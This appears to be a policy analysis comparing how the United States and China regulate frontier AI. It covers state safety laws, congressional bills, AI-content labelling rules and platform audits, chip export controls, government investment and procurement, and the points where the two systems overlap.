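New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration for the companies it covers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They too must publish safety frameworks, but they have only 72 hours to report a critical incident. If a company discovered one on 1 March, its report would be due by 4 March in New York and by 16 March in California.

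New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation. That is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered and a trivial amount for OpenAI or Google, so the publicity would probably hurt more than the fine.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026 and which also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The federal pledge brings auditors in a year earlier, but only Illinois requires an audit by law.

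None of the three laws requires a developer to get official approval before launching a model. They mostly require companies to disclose how they plan to handle severe risks and what went wrong when they failed. State officials can compare a company's conduct with its published framework, but unlike the NSA, they don't run their own tests.

These laws may not last. In December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI regulations, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress adopt a single national standard, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026).

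### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have since proposed national rules much stricter than any state's. By early December 2026, there were three serious bills on frontier AI. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues consider a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

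| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Rule on release | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Developer needs approval before every release | Model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |

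The MONITOR Act is the closest to a conventional licensing law. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the strongest of the three according to Hashim and colleagues, partly because it covers models that a company uses only internally. China's filing system doesn't cover those models. The June order barely covers them, because its 30 days of access are counted back from a planned release.

The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require human oversight of AI development. CAISI could in effect stop a company from handing its AI research over entirely to AI systems. This would be a large job for CAISI as it is now. The act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

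Most of the act's measures would not start until 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. The world's most capable model when the act passed would probably be outdated by the time the full testing rules applied.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, and Maloy is its only Republican sponsor. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, which improves the chances of a vote. But Duball reported in September that Trump still opposed federal AI legislation, so supporters would have to change his mind or find enough Republicans to override a veto.

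### Registers of algorithms and AI systems

The United States has no general equivalent of China's algorithm registry. For example, no federal law requires a video app to tell the government how it recommends videos.

New York's new register is the closest in form to China's, but it lists developers, who must register based on their revenue and the kind of model they build. A small company with an influential recommendation algorithm would have to register in China but not in New York. California comes closer in content because a separate law, AB 2013, requires companies that offer generative AI to the public to post a summary of their training data. Companies post these summaries on their own websites, so officials and the public have no central register to search.

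The federal government keeps an inventory only of the AI systems that its own agencies use. In December 2020, Trump ordered agencies to list them, and Congress wrote the duty into law two years later. Each agency publishes a list of its AI uses, such as sorting benefit claims or analysing medical scans. Intelligence agencies and national security systems are exempt, so the inventory would leave out an NSA system for finding software flaws. A private company's product appears only if a covered agency uses it.

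## How do the two countries require AI-generated content to be labelled?

An AI-generated picture can carry two kinds of label. A visible label is a notice that people can see, such as the words "AI-generated" in a corner. A hidden label is a mark in the file that software can use to identify the picture as AI-generated. China requires both. The United States has no general federal labelling requirement, and California, which has the most comprehensive state law, now requires AI developers to add only a hidden label.

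### China's labelling rules

China's labelling measures, which the CAC and three other agencies issued in March 2025, took effect on 1 September. They build on the 2023 deep synthesis rules but cover any text, image, audio, video or virtual scene that AI generates, according to the translation in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). A companion standard, GB 45438-2025, gives the exact specifications. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* calls it the country's first mandatory national standard on AI.

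Visible labels are compulsory for services that might confuse or mislead the public, which include chatbots, voice cloning and image generators. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, a full translation of the standard, lists these requirements:

| Medium | What people must see or hear |
|---|---|
| Text | "AI" with "generated" or "synthesised" at the beginning, middle or end, or a superscript "AI" |
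| Image | The same wording at an edge or corner, in letters at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side |
| Audio | A spoken notice, or the rhythm short-long-short-short, which is Morse code for "AI" |
| Video | The same wording and letter size as for images, from the opening frame, for at least two seconds |
| Virtual scene | The same wording and letter size, in the opening frame |
| Chat window | A notice that stays on screen, beside the content or elsewhere in the window |

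On an image 1,080 pixels wide and 1,920 high, the letters in the visible label must be at least 54 pixels high. If a user asks for a copy without this label, the company may supply one if its service agreement explains the user's own duty to label, and it must keep a log for at least six months. The copy must still carry the hidden label.

The hidden label is a field called "AIGC" in the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with an image or video. It records that AI made the content, which company's service produced it, and a unique number the company gave the file. Companies can add a digital signature to expose later tampering. They can also embed an invisible watermark in the picture itself, which is much harder to delete than metadata, but the standard doesn't require this.

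Platforms that carry other people's posts have to check each file for a hidden label. If they find one, they must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If they find none but the user says AI made the content, they must tell viewers that it may be AI-generated. If the user says nothing but the platforms detect a visible label or other traces of AI, they must mark the content as suspected of being AI-generated. In all three cases, they must also write their conclusion, their own name and another number into the file. They don't have to add a label if they find no label or other trace of AI and the user hasn't said that AI made the content.

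Users must declare AI content when they post it. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter or forge a label, or supply tools for doing so. Companies also submit their labelling materials when they file algorithms or undergo safety assessments.

### California's law and the gaps around it

*New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative*, published by the law firm Morgan Lewis in August 2026, describes federal efforts on AI disclosure as still at an early stage. Congress has acted on one kind of deepfake through the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The act creates no general duty to label AI-generated content.

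Most state laws are narrow too. More than twenty states regulate deepfakes in election campaigns, often by requiring a disclaimer, and New York makes advertisers disclose AI-generated performers.

California's AI Transparency Act is much broader. When it took effect on 2 August 2026, it applied to generators with more than a million monthly users, whose developers had to embed a hidden mark and offer users a visible one. On 30 September an amendment, SB 1000, removed both the size threshold and the requirement to offer a visible mark, with immediate effect. In the bill's text, published by the news organisation CalMatters (2026), legislators found that conflicting visible and hidden information damages trust.

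The act now covers any developer of an image, video or audio generator that the public can use in California. As far as technically feasible, the developer must embed a hidden mark that is extremely hard to remove. It must also offer a free tool for checking whether a file came from its system. Unlike China's rules, the act doesn't require labels on text.

The two hidden marks overlap, but neither contains everything in the other:

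| Information in the hidden mark | China | California |
|---|---|---|
| AI made the content | Yes | Yes, and whether AI created or altered it |
| Company behind the AI service | Yes | Yes |
| Name and version of the AI system | No | Yes |
| Date and time | No | Yes |
| Unique number for the file | Yes | Yes |
| Platform that distributed it | Yes | No |

From 1 January 2027, the act will require platforms with more than two million monthly users to check for hidden marks, show users what they find and not knowingly remove the marks, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026). From the same day, sites that offer AI models for download must not knowingly distribute generators that don't add these marks. This could affect Chinese open-weight image models on American sites. The rule will be hard to enforce because people who run a model on their own computers can try to remove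 the code that adds the mark.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) requires makers of phones, cameras and recorders to ensure that devices first produced for sale in the state from 1 January 2028 mark genuine recordings by default. China's labelling measures have no equivalent requirement.

California can seek $5,000 per violation and count each day as a separate violation. A platform that broke the law throughout January 2027 would owe $155,000 if a court counted one violation a day, a very small sum for a company the size of Meta. The act could also lose its force if Congress overrides state AI laws.

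### The industry standard

California's act requires a hidden mark that works with industry standards, but the act doesn't name a standard. A leading candidate is the one from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. According to C2PA, Meta and TikTok both sit on its steering committee.

Under the C2PA standard, a camera or AI tool writes a record of how it made a file and signs the record cryptographically. Other software can then check who signed it and whether anyone has changed the file since. The signature can't stop someone from deleting the record or taking a screenshot.

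China has its own format for the hidden label. In August 2025, TC260 published a guide to writing the label into image files, according to Digital Policy Alert. The guide uses XMP, a common system for storing information about a file, with field names that TC260 defines. American software can therefore read the Chinese label, but its developers have to program it to interpret the fields.

The split was visible before either law took effect. Feng reported in *TikTok automatically tags external AI-generated content* that in 2024 TikTok began labelling AI content from other services by reading its metadata, while Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, published its own standard.

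### One image, from a Chinese app to X and back

On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues uploaded images and videos from ten AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube for *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026). One was a photorealistic image of a person walking down a street, made with Kling, a generator from the Chinese company Kuaishou. It carried a visible watermark and China's hidden label with the value for confirmed AI content, but no C2PA record.

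Instagram, TikTok and X all failed to label the image. YouTube wasn't part of this test because it doesn't accept image uploads.

The platforms may sometimes read the Chinese label. TikTok labelled Kling's video, and three of the four platforms labelled a video from HappyHorse, another generator that writes the Chinese field. But YouTube also labelled a video from Luma that had no hidden mark, so it must have detected AI some other way. An image from CapCut, an editing app that ByteDance created, carried a C2PA record instead, and Instagram and TikTok both labelled it.

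The researchers then downloaded their posts where the platforms allowed it. Most of the original metadata was gone, but the invisible watermarks that Google's and OpenAI's tools can detect survived. Kling's image had none of these watermarks, so a person who saved it from X would probably get a file with the visible watermark and no hidden label.

The study didn't test what happens when the image is posted back in China, but the Chinese rules suggest that an image confirmed as AI-generated when it left would return with a less certain label or none. If the person posts the saved image on Douyin and declares that it is AI-generated, Douyin must label it as possibly AI-generated. If they don't declare it, Douyin might notice the watermark and label the image as suspected AI-generated. If they have also cropped out the watermark, Douyin may find nothing and add no label.

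California's new duties may not fix this. From January, X must not knowingly strip hidden marks, but AB 2713 exempts marks that don't fit "widely adopted specifications" from an established standards body. China's standard is arguably widely adopted, since it is mandatory nationwide, and TC260 is arguably an established body, but the text leaves both points unclear.

Kling's Chinese label may not satisfy California's law, which also requires the model's version and the date. China's field doesn't record either, but California's law lets a developer supply them through a permanent web link.

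### How often labels work

Platforms label more AI-generated content than they used to, but they still miss much of it. For an audit published in October 2025, Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, uploaded 516 AI-generated posts to five platforms, and the platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. In Indicator's second audit, in March 2026, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 percent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, about 14 percent.

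Six months later, Rijsbosch and colleagues found labels on 36 of their 59 uploads, or 61 percent. They made these uploads from 17 files, 15 of which carried a detectable hidden mark, so most of the unlabelled uploads had a mark that could be detected. The sample was small and came from one new account on each platform. It also used a different mix of tools from Indicator's, which makes it hard to say how much the platforms improved.

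These uploads were easy cases because nobody had tried to hide where the files came from. The researchers also searched existing posts for words such as "war", "police" and "Trump", and identified 43 deepfakes by eye, of which only 14 had a platform label. People who want to deceive can remove the marks or use a tool that never adds them. Checking tools are also unreliable. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen companies, found six, and fooled five of them.

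None of these audits covered platforms inside China. By the time the measures took effect, companies including DeepSeek, Douyin and Xiaohongshu had introduced watermarks, disclaimers or detection tools, according to Caixin Global (2025). This shows that they responded to the rules, but not how many AI-generated posts they miss. Billo's *Platform AI labeling in 2026* (2026), a guide for advertisers, reports that the CAC warned three ByteDance services about missing labels in April 2026, which suggests some enforcement.

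### Is labelling the easiest place to cooperate?

There is quite a good case for starting safety cooperation with labelling, because the two governments could discuss it without revealing anything about their strongest models or classified tests. Both sides also say they are worried about fabricated information. A CAC official called labelling "a shared consensus among many countries" in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, and California's legislators cite election misinformation and fraud.

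California has already done something similar with the European Union, without a treaty. Three experts who led work on the EU's labelling code say California's act was instrumental in defining their rules, which align with it (Senator Josh Becker's office, *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, 2026). China and the United States could aim for less, such as a public table matching Chinese fields to C2PA fields, and an understanding that platforms in each country will read both kinds.

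It is less clear who would agree to this for the United States. The CAC runs China's system, but no US federal agency has an equivalent labelling duty to administer, and California can't make agreements on behalf of the federal government. Engineers could do much of the work through standards bodies, where companies already meet. They would still have to agree on basics such as how to number files. According to IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the news industry, there is no globally recognised system for numbering individual pieces of content.

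Privacy is a harder problem. China's hidden label contains the company's name and a unique number, but not the user's name. If the company can match that number to an account, the authorities can ask who owns the account, and Chinese services generally have to verify their users' identities. The measures also require companies to share more label information to help fight crime.

Someone in China might use a domestic app to make a satirical picture of an official and post it anonymously on X. If X strips the metadata, the label becomes useless, but this also removes a number that could be traced back to the person. An agreement between the two countries to preserve each other's labels would remove that protection.

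California's mark also needs a unique number, which a developer could presumably match to an account. But the act bars checking tools from revealing personal information without consent, and it doesn't require platforms to preserve data that someone could reasonably link to a particular user. A platform could use that exclusion to justify deleting a Chinese file number while keeping the field that marks the image as AI-generated. Keeping the field without the number seems the safest basis for an agreement, because viewers mostly need to know that AI made a picture and rarely need the number.

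Free speech protections limit what the United States could offer in return. China requires ordinary users to declare AI content, but an American law that did the same would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which also restricts the government's power to compel speech. In October 2024, a federal judge blocked most of a separate California law on election deepfakes. That law required parodies to carry a label in text so large that it could fill the screen and obscure the parody itself.

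Hidden marks are probably easier to defend, since they don't change how the picture looks and carry plain facts about its origin. Developers could still argue that the state is forcing them to speak, and the platform duties due in January are more vulnerable to that argument because they show viewers a notice. American negotiators could therefore discuss with some confidence how software reads hidden marks, but they could not safely promise to copy China's visible labels or the duty it places on users.

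## How do the two governments steer their AI industries?

Both governments also shape AI by investing in companies, controlling which chips those companies can get, buying their products and helping them sell abroad. These measures have little to do with filing, testing or labeling.

Both governments published national AI plans in the summer of 2025. The White House released its AI Action Plan on 23 July, with more than 90 federal actions, many of them meant to remove regulation, build data centres faster or spread American AI abroad. In August, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, set targets for AI Plus, a programme to spread AI through the economy. Beijing wants AI applications across 90 percent of large parts of the economy by 2030, according to *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (Singer, 2025). In testimony to a House committee, *Competing AI strategies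 for the US and China*, Chan (2026) argues that Chinese policymakers care less about artificial general intelligence than about getting AI into factories, hospitals and government offices.

### Money and ownership

The largest sum China has made public is $138 billion for a national venture capital guidance fund, which has robotics as a key target, according to Chan. A guidance fund uses some state money to attract more from local governments and private investors. This one is due to run for 20 years and also covers other technologies, so AI companies will get only part of the money and will get it slowly. Beijing also set up a chip fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024 and an AI fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) in January 2025.

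AI Plus depends heavily on money from outside the central government. Singer describes a method that China used for internet businesses in the 2010s, in which the central government announced what it wanted, local governments and private investors paid for much of it, and many projects failed while some succeeded. He expected it to work less well for AI. Venture capital for Chinese AI startups fell by nearly half in early 2025, and many local governments were deep in debt. Hospitals also need months or years to fit AI into their routines, so their AI projects need patient investors. Singer was writing in September 2025, and funding may have improved since then. Two model developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, raised money by listing in Hong Kong in January 2026.

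In August 2025 the US government became a shareholder in the chipmaker Intel, taking 9.9 percent for about $8.9 billion, most of which it had already promised the company in grants. The stake's value later reached $61 billion, then fell to about $41 billion by late October 2026, according to 金融界's *特朗普政府持股版图横跨40多家公司，投入约300亿美元！* (2026), a Chinese financial site's summary of American reporting. The government has no seat on Intel's board and no extra right to information, and it must usually vote with the board, according to 中财网's *美国政府267亿投30家公司 英特尔持股已值420亿* (2026).

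By then Washington had announced 43 deals involving shares or the right to buy them, worth roughly $30 billion. Many have nothing to do with AI, and one concerns Venezuelan oil. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* (2026) reported in November that the government could take a stake in Nvidia next. Ehsan's *Trump's Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies* (2026) notes that counts differ partly because no agency publishes an official list.

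Trump has also suggested giving the public a stake in AI labs. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, reported in June that no legal mechanism existed for this. A month later, OpenAI's Sam Altman was suggesting a 5 percent government stake in each leading AI company, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. At a valuation of $850 billion, 5 percent of OpenAI alone would be worth $42.5 billion, more than the government has put into all 43 deals combined.

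Washington also takes a share of some chip sales. In August 2025, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China. In December, Trump set the share at 25 percent for a more powerful Nvidia chip, the H200. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so in January 2026 the administration put a 25 percent tariff on imports of these chips instead. The tariff applies when the chips enter the United States for testing on their way to China.

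### American chip controls

The Commerce Department began restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China in October 2022. It has changed direction several times since (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, 2025; Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

| Date | US decision |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools |
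| October 2023 | Tightens the restrictions |
| January 2025 | Issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that also covers some model weights |
| April 2025 | Halts sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China |
| May 2025 | Announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | Lets H20 sales resume |
| January 2026 | Starts considering H200 sales case by case |
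| November 2026 | Restricts remote access and formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule |

Before January 2026, US officials would normally have refused a licence to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Under the new rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), they can approve a sale if the exporter meets several conditions. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Nvidia must also show that American customers won't have to wait longer, and it can send China at most half as many H200s as it ships to customers in the United States.

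In July, Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that H200 exports had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In November, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips and that officials had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies.

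Chips approved for export to China may still never be shipped. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the third quarter of 2026 and then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). If the US government took a full 25 percent of those sales, it would receive about $600 million. Earning money from each licensed chip gives the government a financial reason to approve sales, which makes it harder to know whether a given approval reflects a judgement about security.

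Chinese companies that couldn't import advanced chips could still rent them in data centres in countries such as Malaysia. The rule of 19 November 2026 restricts this. Suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H200 scores about 15,800, so a cluster of roughly 760 would reach the threshold, which is small by current standards. Operators can't avoid the threshold by dividing the chips between linked sites.

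Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. Many sales to American-owned companies in those five countries are exempt, though exporters must report them.

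The Commerce Department issued this rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, therefore also leads a department that helped write the latest chip controls.

### China's countermeasures

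Beijing has its own controls on American chips, so a company such as ByteDance can need permission from both governments to use the same chip. Beijing blocked H200 imports for months, then began approving them case by case. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had received their first deliveries. Each company's American licence is understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but Beijing requires most of them to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Hong Kong is the obvious place to put them, but it lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

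China has also restricted exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and chipmaking equipment. It began requiring licences for several of them in April 2025. That October it announced much wider controls, which it suspended after Trump and Xi met.

China's main response has been to build a domestic chip industry. Chan reports that Chinese companies supplied nearly 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had at least 90 percent before 2023. Chinese chips are weaker, so they probably provide a smaller share of the country's computing power. Chinese manufacturers also can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, and older machines produce more defective chips at a higher cost.

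Chan thinks American controls have slowed Chinese AI in the short term but may speed up China's chipmaking in the long term. The first effect is easier to establish, since Chinese labs are short of computing power. China had wanted its own chip industry for decades before the controls, so it is hard to know how much of its recent progress would have happened without them.

### Government purchasing

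A government can also favour a company by becoming its customer. Chinese officials do this through procurement and partnerships with state-owned enterprises, including purchases that support domestic chipmakers. In November 2025, regulators reportedly told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips and to remove foreign ones from projects less than 30 percent complete. This guarantees a market for Huawei and its Chinese competitors, even if the data centres would prefer Nvidia chips.

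In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The same month, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Developers can still sell other models to the public, but a company that wants federal contracts has a reason to adjust its main product to meet these requirements.

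The US government also works with AI companies on research. Trump's November 2025 executive order launching the Genesis Mission directs the Energy Department to combine federal scientific data, supercomputers and AI models in one research platform. The order relies on companies for much of the technology and provides no new money by itself.

### Pressure on individual companies

The clearest case of the US government pressing one AI company to change its terms was the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026. Anthropic already supplied its model, Claude, for classified work. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to let the military use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

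On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. Anthropic sued in March.

The US government still wanted Anthropic's technology, and by early June the NSA was using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks, according to reports cited by The Cairo Review. That use, and the Commerce Department's controls on Fable later that month, fit better with the Chinese analysts' view that safety commitments won't stop Washington than with the view that American labs are independent, which a Chinese official could take Anthropic's refusal to prove.

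The Cairo Review describes China's approach as "state steering". Officials there can pressure a company through party channels, cybersecurity reviews, model filing or its access to computing power, so they rarely need to take it over. A takeover could also drive away leading researchers and slow the release of new models. Disputes between Chinese labs and officials seldom become public, so it is hard to tell how often companies refuse requests or what happens when they do.

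### Selling AI abroad

On the day the White House published the AI Action Plan, Trump signed an order to promote "full-stack" AI export packages. Groups of American companies can offer a foreign buyer chips, data centres, models and applications together, and the US government helps with financing and diplomacy. The chip controls of November 2026 partly work against this, because a Malaysian company now needs a licence for hardware that the US government also wants to promote.

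Chinese companies compete largely by giving models away. Chan notes that Chinese open-weight models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, and that Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent are selling more AI services in emerging markets. He adds that American companies, which charge for most of their models, earn far more from them.

Beijing has set up an organization for its international work on AI. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Members include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil, but not the United States. WAICO is outside the United Nations system, although Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. Xi Jinping also promised developing countries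 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

WAICO may help Chinese companies find customers, although it is not formally a trade body and its founding agreement is about making AI beneficial, safe and fair. Officials who learn to use AI in Chinese-run courses will probably know Chinese models best, and any standards the organization produces could suit companies that already follow Chinese standards.

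### Is either industry "state-directed"?

The phrase fits the American industry poorly if it means that the government pays for AI or decides what companies build. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Chan. All of Washington's equity deals total roughly $30 billion, less than 5 percent of that. Washington has more influence through its power to block things, as Nvidia and Anthropic have found.

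China's government has more ways to steer companies than the US government does, but Chinese companies don't always follow its plans. DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about building artificial general intelligence, while official policy focuses on practical uses. According to Chan, Chinese labs have also kept up partly by using smuggled American chips and computing power rented overseas, while Beijing wanted the industry to become self-sufficient.

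Chinese local governments often chase the same fashionable industries whether or not they suit the area. In July 2025, Xi publicly questioned whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. His need to raise the question suggests that Beijing controls the AI industry less closely than some Americans assume. The term "state-directed" fits China's chip programme better, because public funds, purchasing rules and import controls all push companies towards the same goal.

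### When a safety rule looks like trade policy

This matters for safety cooperation because a government that owns, funds or promotes AI companies gains when their foreign competitors do badly. A rival government may suspect that any rule the first government makes about AI risk is meant to help those companies. The Cairo Review warns that if Washington treats advanced AI only as an asset to keep from China, Beijing will see "every safety standard as a potential instrument of exclusion".

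The November chip rule could easily create such a suspicion. Washington justifies it on security grounds, but the exemption for American-owned companies makes it easier for an American cloud provider to expand in Malaysia than for a local one. Indonesia and Brazil joined WAICO in July and came under the new licensing requirement four months later. No evidence connects the two events, and smuggling is enough to explain the requirement, but Chinese officials have an obvious reason to wonder whether joining WAICO played a part.

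American officials can have the same doubts about China. Its filing system keeps a foreign chatbot off the market until regulators approve it, and the state funds Chinese competitors. An American company whose application stalled would struggle to show whether regulators objected to its model's content or were protecting a local company.

Suppose the NSA found that a Chinese open-weight model was dangerously good at hacking, and Washington urged other countries not to use it. The finding might be correct, but Beijing couldn't check it because the test is classified. American officials would also be offering many of those countries an American model as part of an export package.

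## How alike are the two systems once the details are compared?

China's model filing has two American counterparts, because the federal government and the states regulate frontier AI separately.

| | Chinese model filing | US federal review | US state laws (California, New York, Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Launching a generative AI service for the public | A developer chooses to submit a closed model with advanced hacking ability | Being a large developer of frontier models |
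| Reviewer | The company or an assessor it hires runs the tests, and regulators review the results | The NSA decides which models qualify, and officials from several agencies take part | No state tests models, but Illinois will require independent audits from 2028 |
| Legal force | Mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory, unless Congress overrides them |
| What the tests measure | Training data and answers | Hacking ability | Whatever the company's own safety framework covers |
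| What the public can see | The test standard and the filed services | Neither the test nor the framework | The company's safety framework |
| Sanction | The service can't launch | None in the order, but the Commerce Department has used export controls against one developer | Fines, up to $1 million for a first violation in New York |
| Open-weight models | Yes, if a company runs one as a public service; unclear if it only publishes the weights | No, according to people briefed on the framework | Yes in California |
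| Internal use | No | Only before a planned release | Yes in California, where the safety framework must address it |

### Where the tools match

The clearest similarity is that both governments now review some models before the public can use them. Both reviews come late in a model's development. A Chinese company files a service when it is ready to launch it, and American officials have reportedly encouraged developers to submit models as close to release as possible. Neither review gives officials much say over whether a company trains a model.

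But the two reviews mostly cover different models. China's applies to any generative AI service for the public. The American framework is secret, but people briefed on it told the news site Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and defines neither term clearly. A travel agency that built its own chatbot would have to file it in China, but the NSA would not review it.

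The same people said that the framework leaves out open-weight models and explicitly avoids restricting them after release. Many of China's strongest models are open-weight, so Beijing would exempt them if it copied the American framework word for word.

China is more open about its tests than the United States. A Chinese company can read the pass marks in a published standard before it starts testing. The White House has withheld its AI evaluation framework even though, unlike the American hacking test, it isn't classified, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Only a select group of companies know the details, Forlini (2026) reports in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

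Outside pre-release review, the two systems are most alike in their hidden labels, which China and California both require. The registers have little in common beyond the name, since China's lists algorithms and New York's lists developers.

### Voluntary on paper

The two systems seem to differ most in legal force. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026), written for clients, says that the American framework relies on incentives, unlike the Chinese and European systems, and doesn't require government approval for release.

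Chinese scholars read the order in much the same way. On 7 June, Fudan University's *The Boundaries of "Voluntary"* (2026) described the order as "a security posture, not a comprehensive regulatory system" and noted that it didn't settle what would happen to a company that declined to take part.

Five days later, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to switch off its newest models. By the end of the month, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had in fact created an involuntary system of preapproval. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* concluded that the government can suspend a company's main product under criteria the public has never seen. In that respect, American developers face more uncertainty than Chinese developers, who know what the tests require.

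Even so, US practice has moved closer to China's for only a few companies. Chinese rules apply to every public chatbot, while US officials are known to have delayed or interrupted access to two developers' models.

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that China turned a registration process into a licensing system, with a state veto over which AI products people can use, and warns that Washington could quickly end up with something similar. China's history partly supports the warning, since companies could launch an algorithm before registering it but must file a chatbot before launching it. A formal American equivalent would probably need an act of Congress, such as the proposed MONITOR Act.

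Matt Petit compares the June order with China's measures in *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, a set of Atlantic Council commentaries by deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues. He thinks the order mirrors Chinese policy on the surface, because both governments want more oversight of frontier models, stronger cybersecurity and wider use of approved models by local industry.

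According to Petit, the two systems differ in what happens after a model is approved. Chinese officials push approved models quickly into factories and other businesses, which send back feedback. The American order gives early access to a small group of trusted partners, and Petit doubts that the benefits will reach local infrastructure without new laws.

Petit's legal comparison is less reliable. He reads section 3(c) of the White House order as a ban on mandatory code audits, but the order doesn't mention code audits. The clause says only that section 3 doesn't authorise a licensing requirement. Petit also says that China approves a model's initial code, but China's filing standards concentrate on training data and the model's answers.

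### Overlap in policy documents

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared the two countries' policies more systematically in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. In April 2024 they collected 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. They read them line by line in the original languages and sorted 430 passages by risk or governance approach. Two of the researchers then graded how far the countries overlapped on each topic and settled disagreements by discussion.

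| Overlap | What the grade means | Risks | Governance approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Most or all of the material agrees | Limited transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
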